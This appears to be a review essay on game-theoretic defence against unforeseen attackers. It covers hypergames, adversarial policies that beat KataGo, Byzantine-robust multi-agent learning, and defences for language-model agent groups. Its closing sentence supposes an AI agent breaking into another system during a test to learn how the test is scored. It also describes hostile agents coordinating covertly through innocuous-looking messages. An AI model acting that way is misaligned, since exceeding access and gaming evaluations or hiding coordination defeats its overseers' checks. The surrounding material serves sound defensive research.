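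Hypergame theory distinguishes levels of awareness. In a first-level hypergame, the players see different games and nobody realises it. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that another may see a different game. A thief who takes the van without wondering why it is unguarded is at the first level, while one who knows that the owner has overlooked it is at the second. The second thief can use this knowledge to plan ahead, for example by avoiding anything that would draw attention to the van.

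The usual solution, hypergame Nash equilibrium, is less useful for unforeseen attacks. It requires one set of strategies to be a Nash equilibrium in every player's version of the game. An attack on the van can't meet this condition, because the owner's version doesn't include that attack. Generalized Nash equilibrium avoids this problem by allowing different strategies in different versions.

Another form of the theory, the hypergame normal form, describes the game from the view of one player, who assigns weights to several versions of the game that the opponent may be playing. It suits the better-informed side. In computer security this may be the defender, for example if intruders don't know that some machines are decoys. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that apply hypergames to agents and found that theoretical uses were common, while practical systems often relied on simplified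 models.

### Allowing for something unknown

A defender may suspect that its list of possible attacks is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Halpern and Rêgo represent this suspicion with a "virtual move", an action that a player thinks someone else may have but can't describe. The player estimates the payoffs that would follow the move and includes them in its own version of the game.

Suppose the owner adds a virtual move called "something else", worth w to the thief. The guard can't cover it, but the owner can make site 1 more tempting by guarding it less. The thief prefers site 1 as long as 4(1 − c) is more than w, so the owner sets the coverage c just below 1 − w/4. For w between 4/3 and 4, the owner's expected loss is then about w/4. With w = 3, coverage is about 1/4 and the loss is about 0.75 instead of 8. If w is above 4, the guard can't keep the thief away from the unknown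 target.

If there is no such target, this caution raises the loss from 0.33 to 0.75 with no benefit. If the unknown attack would be worth 3 to the thief and the owner would lose 8, the lower coverage is better when the attack has more than about a 5 per cent chance of existing. If the owner would lose 20, the threshold is about 2 per cent.

Halpern compares the estimate for a virtual move to the way a chess program searches a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates the value of the position it has reached. A programmer can check such estimates against the results of many finished games, but the owner has no similar record for "something else". The three numbers in the calculation also differ in how much evidence there can be for them.

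The loss is the easiest to estimate, because the owner can't lose more than everything the business is worth, however the attack works.

The defender could estimate the probability that an attack will use a new method from how often new methods have appeared. I. J. Good published a rule for such estimates in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as the share of past observations whose kind has occurred only once. If 3 of 60 burglaries at similar offices each used a method seen in no other burglary, the estimated chance that the next one will use a new method is 5 per cent. The rule assumes that future burglaries resemble past ones, which is doubtful if thieves choose a method because nobody expects it.

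The value to the thief is the hardest to judge, though past attacks give some evidence. A thief who attacks site 1 at c = 0.66 expects a payoff of 1.36, so any other attack this thief knows about is presumably worth no more than that. This inference does not apply to the next thief, and it fails if the thief attacked site 1 to mislead the defender.

Halpern and Rêgo point out that a virtual move may also stand for something that doesn't exist. They suggest that a player who suspects a gap in their knowledge might delay a decision or try to learn more. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a target like the van exists. Finding it would cut the loss from 8 to 0.46, so a search that was sure to find it would be worth up to about 0.38 per attack.

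A player who has just noticed a possible move by an opponent must still judge how likely the opponent is to use it. Halpern lists how to make this judgment as an open problem.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Players can also know every move and still be unaware of what some of them lead to. Halpern and Rêgo give chess as an example. The clearest measurements of this kind of unawareness come from Go, in which two players place stones on a board to surround territory. Because the rules specify every legal move, a Go program can overlook only the consequences of those moves.

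The relevant measure is exploitability, which in a two-player zero-sum game is the difference between the best value a player could guarantee and the value its strategy guarantees. If the guard's opponent only wants to cause harm, the plan c = 2/3 limits the loss to 10/3 and the maximin plan limits it to 5/6, so the exploitability of c = 2/3 is 2.5. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates exploitability exactly for small games and warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle agents that only exploit those opponents' flaws.

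Go has too many positions for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability exactly, but an adversary trained to beat the program can give a lower bound. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries could make only legal moves, but during training they could query KataGo's neural network to see how it would respond to any position.

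The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead. It tricked KataGo into ending the game too early by passing. A simple rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against the repaired program. This adversary exploited KataGo's misjudgement of large ring-shaped groups of stones, and won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 "visits" per move. Visits measure how much the program searches, and at this setting KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training it used about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

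The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats. In the games it lost to the adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring-shaped group.

A perfect player would win at least half its games against any opponent if it played each colour equally often. KataGo's guaranteed win rate at 4,096 visits was at most about 3 per cent, although it beat every ordinary opponent. Strength against familiar opponents therefore doesn't imply a high guaranteed win rate. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

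Human players can exploit it too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90 per cent of the time. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, so Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone head start and extra time when he played KataGo in 2026, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains. Shin won by two games to one, according to 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026), a Korean newspaper report.

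### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include ring-shaped positions in its training. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game, but after further training the adversary won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on these positions. The second put a program through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and the program learned to defend against it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

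The table shows how often adversaries trained against each defended program beat it.

| Defence | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
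| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 per cent came from a new kind of attack, and training it took only 6 per cent as much computing as training the program. Most of the other attacks again exploited ring-shaped groups. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer made the same observation about the attacks on the nine-round program and the vision transformer. The programs had encountered many examples of the problem but still hadn't learned the general idea, which Tseng and colleagues say is easy to explain to a novice.

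After nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on. The adversary that won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits won just 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little computing. In their nine-round procedure, searching for attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if researchers could find attacks with less computing.

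Ju, Wu and colleagues later combined the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), cutting the success rate of one adversary program from 70 to 24 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the earlier defences had also done well against known adversaries. Tseng and colleagues attacked no version of KataGo newer than May 2024, so their results don't show whether the version Shin played has the same weakness.

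Both groups of researchers also suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program. Ding tested two such methods in a two-player fighting game. The resulting agents were generally harder to exploit than one trained in the single-player version, but a newly trained opponent learned to beat each of them more than half the time. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics.

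All these adversaries practised against a fixed program. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update the program while an adversary is still looking for a weakness. An attacker who can practise on a private copy would still have the advantage of surprise in the first real game.

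## Unknown adversaries among trained and language-model agents

A Go player always knows who the opponent is, but in a team of robots or programs, the adversary may be one of the members. Cooperative reinforcement learning makes this dangerous because it trains several agents together for a shared reward, and each learns to rely on the others. If one breaks down or an attacker takes it over, the rest may keep cooperating with it.

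### Hijacked teammates as a Bayesian game

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives every agent one of two types, cooperative or adversarial. The types are drawn at random at the start of each episode (one run of the task) and stay fixed throughout. At most one agent is adversarial, and an attacker can replace its actions with any others. The remaining agents see only part of the situation and don't know one another's types.

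The attacker's payoff is the exact opposite of the team's reward, so the agents know what a hostile agent would want but not which agents are hostile. As with the maximin strategy, this assumes the most harmful aim possible.

The agents update their beliefs as they watch one another. Half the time in training, there is no hostile agent. The rest of the time there is one, and each agent is equally likely to be it, so each agent in a team of four is hostile with probability 1/8. A loyal agent knows that it isn't hostile itself, which raises the probability for each teammate to 1/7. If a teammate then does something that a hostile agent would do six times as often as a loyal one, the probability that this teammate is hostile rises to 1/2, and after a second such action to 6/7.

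Each agent looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ_θ p(θ | H) min V_θ(s),

where θ is a possible assignment of types, H is what the agent has seen so far, V_θ(s) is the team's expected future reward from state s under those types, and the minimum is over everything the hostile agent might do. When every agent's policy does this and the attacker's is the most harmful reply, the result is an "ex interim" equilibrium. Li and colleagues interpret earlier methods as seeking an "ex ante" equilibrium, which uses the prior p(θ) throughout.

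One of their test games shows the difference. Two agents choose between two actions 100 times. In one state they succeed by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. Suppose each success earns a point and the agents share a convention for what to do. Two loyal agents then score 100. A hostile partner who knows the convention can keep a loyal agent who follows it from scoring any points, while an agent who chooses by tossing a coin averages 50 with any partner.

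With two agents, a loyal agent initially believes that its partner is hostile with probability 1/3. If it never updates this belief, it should always follow the convention, which gives an average score of 67. If it does update, it can follow the convention until its partner breaks the convention, and toss a coin each round after that. It then scores 100 with a loyal partner and 49.5 with one that is hostile from the first round, for an average of 83.

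Li and colleagues proved that an ex interim equilibrium exists in finite games if agents may randomize, and that, as time goes to infinity, the equilibrium's policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against the worst attacker. The second proof relies on the agents eventually learning the true types, but they cannot learn the type of a hijacked agent that behaves exactly like a loyal one. In the two-action game, a hijacked agent gains nothing by waiting, because every round of cooperation earns the team a point. But in a game where one bad action can ruin everything, it could cooperate until it takes that action.

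### Training and testing the team

Exact updating would require each agent to know its teammates' policies, which it won't in real use. EIR-MAPPO, the training method, instead uses a neural network to estimate the types from what the agent has seen. It trains this network together with the team and an attacker. The attacker learns in every round and the team only in every fifth or tenth, so the team always trains against an attacker whose behaviour is close to the most harmful response. Li and colleagues proved that this training converges to the equilibrium, but only under strong assumptions.

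They tested it in the two-action game, a game where agents gather food on a grid, and a StarCraft battle in which four soldiers, one of them hijacked, fight three computer-controlled enemies. After training, they froze the team's policy and trained new attackers against it, hijacking each member in turn. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three games, and did as well as a team that was told who had been hijacked. As with the Go adversaries, the harm done by trained attackers is only a lower bound on the harm possible.

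In the StarCraft battle, agents trained with a fixed prior were easier to mislead. In one case, two wounded soldiers fell back, apparently mistaking the hijacked soldier's advance for help, and left a third to be killed. EIR-MAPPO's soldiers protected their wounded and concentrated their fire.

The researchers also tested the methods against randomly acting agents, false observations, and attackers trained against other teams. EIR-MAPPO's average reward over all the attacks was 5.81 per cent higher than the other methods' in the game with two actions, 5.88 per cent higher in the food game and 25.45 per cent higher in StarCraft.

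These tests are easier for the team than real sabotage would be. A hijacked soldier couldn't shoot its teammates, and the researchers switched off collisions in the food game so that a hijacked agent couldn't block the others. In both games, the attacker could do little except mislead its teammates and withhold help.

### Learning without a prior

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, drop the prior and allow any number of compromised agents, as long as the same agents stay compromised throughout. A central planner announces an action for every agent, but the compromised ones may secretly take a different action. The planner observes the reward and the next state, but not what each agent actually did. The goal is to find the policy with the highest guaranteed reward against the compromised agents.

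The planner's best policy depends on whether the compromised agents see the planned actions before they act. If they do, the planner loses nothing by using a policy without randomness, just as the guard gained nothing by randomizing when the thief could see where the guard stood. If they don't, the planner may need to randomize.

The harder problem is that a hostile agent may behave well while the planner is learning. Suppose the owner of the two sites hires a second guard, and one of the two, A or B, has taken a bribe to let a thief in. The owner should send the honest guard to the records, which limits the loss to 1 instead of 5. But if the bribed guard has behaved well every night, the owner has no evidence of which one it is. If the owner sends A to the records with probability x, the guaranteed limit on the expected loss is 1 + 4x if A took the bribe and 1 + 4(1 − x) if B did. However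 many quiet nights have passed, at least one of these limits is 3 or more, which is at least 2 higher than if the owner knew which guard was honest.

Sun and Wang proved that no learning method can avoid this. They measure "security regret", the total amount by which the guarantees of the policies used fall short of the best possible guarantee. It is the sum of two parts:

security regret = return regret + response gap.

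Return regret compares the best guarantee with the team's expected rewards under the attacks that took place. The response gap is how much worse those attacks could have been. In the proof, two situations produce identical observations and no return regret, but in at least one of them the security regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

Their algorithm keeps the expected return regret to the order of

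H²S√(AK),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and K the number of episodes. It never tries to work out who is compromised. With ten steps, twenty states and two agents that have four actions each, the average regret per episode falls below a tenth of the highest possible reward after about 64 million episodes (ignoring constants). The best earlier bound would need twenty times as many. Both figures are realistic only in simulation.

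The planner can learn to defend against an attacker that always does as much damage as it can, because such an attacker leaves no response gap. An attacker that sometimes does less can keep the gap large, much like the thief who used site 1 as bait. Sun and Wang also describe an extension of Li and colleagues' framework to agents with different goals. The extension computes equilibria that withstand a set number of corrupted agents.

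### What changes when the agents use language

In many newer systems, the agents are built on large language models and can use software tools and message one another in ordinary language. Schroeder de Witt argues that checking each agent separately can't secure such a system, because agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

Language-model agents have too many possible actions to list. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible sequences of a hundred words. Nearly all are nonsense, but nobody can list the harmful ones with a payoff for each, as DOBSS or a maximin calculation would require. Reading the messages doesn't solve the problem either, because, according to Schroeder de Witt, agents can coordinate through messages that look harmless even to an observer who sees all of them.

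The agents may also work for different people. Li and colleagues treat each agent as either loyal or hostile to the team, but a shopping agent that no one has hijacked may still mislead the seller's agent while faithfully serving its customer. A prior over agent types would then have to cover whatever the customers might want.

Agents are very easy to copy, which weakens guarantees that assume a limit on the number of adversaries. Byzantine agreement among ten agents can withstand three traitors, but if anyone may add agents, an attacker can add enough traitors to break it. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. If one message can mislead all ten agents, they offer little more protection than one.

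Hostile influence can also spread. Two hostile agents among ten are within the Byzantine limit, but if each persuades one other agent, four agents behave wrongly and the guarantee fails. *INFA-Guard* (2026), which proposes a defence against this, measures both the share of agents that behave wrongly and the performance of the whole group, such as whether the majority's answer is right. The majority can still be right when four agents out of ten are wrong, so a correct majority answer doesn't show how close the group is to failing.

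### Combining answers from hostile agents

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) tests systems in which a manager program splits a task into parts, sends each part to a group of agents who answer independently, and combines their answers. Each system had four groups of ten agents, with two hostile agents in one group, or 5 per cent of the total. The paper compares six ways of combining answers on 500 tasks from education, finance, healthcare, law and news.

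The table shows how often the final answer was wrong when the hostile agents had prepared for one of the other five methods. These agents knew the honest agents' answers and which language model the manager used. Each range covers the different methods they had prepared for.

| How the manager combines the answers | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|
| Summarizes all of them | 66–92% |
| Picks the one whose author reports the most confidence | 43–94% |
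| Picks the one that a trained model rates most reliable | 53–83% |
| Picks the one that several evaluator models score highest | 49–56% |
| Discards suspicious answers and summarizes the rest | 59–82% |
| Picks the one most similar to the others (SecMAS) | 0% |

Without hostile agents, the attack success rate was 0 per cent for every method. Against the method with several evaluators, hostile agents succeeded in 50 per cent of tasks on average when they knew nothing about the honest answers, the method or the manager's model, and in 92 per cent when they knew all three. Against SecMAS, they never succeeded in more than 2 per cent of tasks in any field, even when they knew all three and had prepared specifically for that method.

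Wang and colleagues' SecMAS converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares answers by cosine similarity, which is at most 1 and is high when two texts mean nearly the same thing. If there are m agents and the designer expects at most f to be hostile, an answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers closest to it. The manager picks the answer with the highest score.

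With ten agents, up to two of them hostile (f = 2), each answer is compared with the six answers closest to it. At most one of the six closest to a hostile answer can also be hostile, so at least five must be honest. A hostile answer can therefore win only if it is close to honest answers.

Setting f too low can leave SecMAS vulnerable, as happened when two agents were hostile and f was 1. Setting it too high barely affected the quality of the answers, so Wang and colleagues suggest f = m/2 − 1, which is 4 for a group of ten. Byzantine agreement can withstand only three traitors in a group that size. SecMAS can withstand more because a trusted manager collects all the answers and a hostile agent can't tell different agents different things. If an attacker takes over the manager, SecMAS offers no protection.

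Wang and colleagues also proved a guarantee. If every honest answer has a similarity to the correct one above 1 − ε, the chosen answer has a similarity above 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

For ten agents and f = 2, C² is about 10, so the guarantee is useful only if honest answers are extremely close to the correct one. Without an attack, the similarity of the system's final answers to the correct ones was about 0.78. If honest answers to the separate parts were no closer than that, ε would be at least 0.22 and the guaranteed similarity would be below −1, which any answer would satisfy. The evidence for SecMAS therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

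Those experiments depended heavily on one language model, GPT-5.6-Sol. It wrote the tasks and the reference answers, helped write the hostile answers, and judged the results. A different company's model did check the reference answers. The tasks also had known correct answers, on which honest agents tend to agree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may succeed, particularly when honest answers vary a lot in quality.

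Larger groups helped only slightly when the share of hostile agents stayed at 20 per cent. With a single agent per group, an attacker who controlled that agent always succeeded. Drawing the agents from more language models also made the attacks less successful, which fits the concern about copies. Designers can use this defence without knowing anything about the attacker.

### Learning what normal behaviour looks like

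According to *RvB* (2026), many defences for such systems target attacks that their designers defined in advance, which leaves unknown attacks uncovered. A defence can model the group's normal behaviour rather than the attacker. *SAIGuard* (2026) trains a program, using only attack-free runs, to reconstruct the state of each agent and of the whole group from the agents' features and the network of links between them. The program raises an alarm, for one agent or for the whole system, when its reconstruction error exceeds a set threshold.

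The tests used groups of eight agents on general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems and tasks with software tools. The method doesn't need a list of attacks, attacker payoffs or a prior, but it does need normal runs that resemble later ones. It may flag a loyal group that receives an unfamiliar kind of task, or miss a hostile agent that stays close to its usual behaviour. The designer also has to choose the thresholds by weighing false alarms against missed attacks.

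### Payoffs in Stackelberg games with language models

Researchers have also begun to apply Stackelberg games to language models. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using security games at three stages of a language model's life cycle. It assumes the same four payoffs per target that airport police and air marshals had to estimate.

For example, a company with two batches of training data and one reviewer who can check only one batch a day would face the same problem as the guard with two sites. The company would need to know how much a saboteur values spoiling each batch, but it knows even less about this than a shop owner, who at least knows what cash is worth to a thief.

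Many other uses of these games avoid this difficulty because the follower isn't really an adversary. *Beyond Local vs. External* (2026) lists several recent examples, including one that treats training from human feedback as a game between a language model and the reward model that scores its answers. The designers write the objectives of both programs, so they know the payoffs. The paper also lists work on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. In that work, the designer has to assume the payoffs of an unknown attacker.

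Language-model agents also have to pay for the computing they use, a cost that older security games ignore. Schroeder de Witt suggests using Halpern and Rafael Pass's equilibrium concept, in which each player subtracts the cost of computing its strategy from its payoff. Even a small cost can matter. At c = 0.66, the two sites are worth almost the same to the thief, so working out which is better earns it only 0.02 more than tossing a coin. If the calculation costs more than that, the thief tosses a coin and the owner's expected loss rises from 0.34 to 1.82.

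An agent's payoff may be hardest to estimate when nobody told the agent to attack. Suppose an agent breaks into another computer system while taking a test. A defender might assume it wants the answers and guard only those, when the agent is trying to find out how the test is scored.
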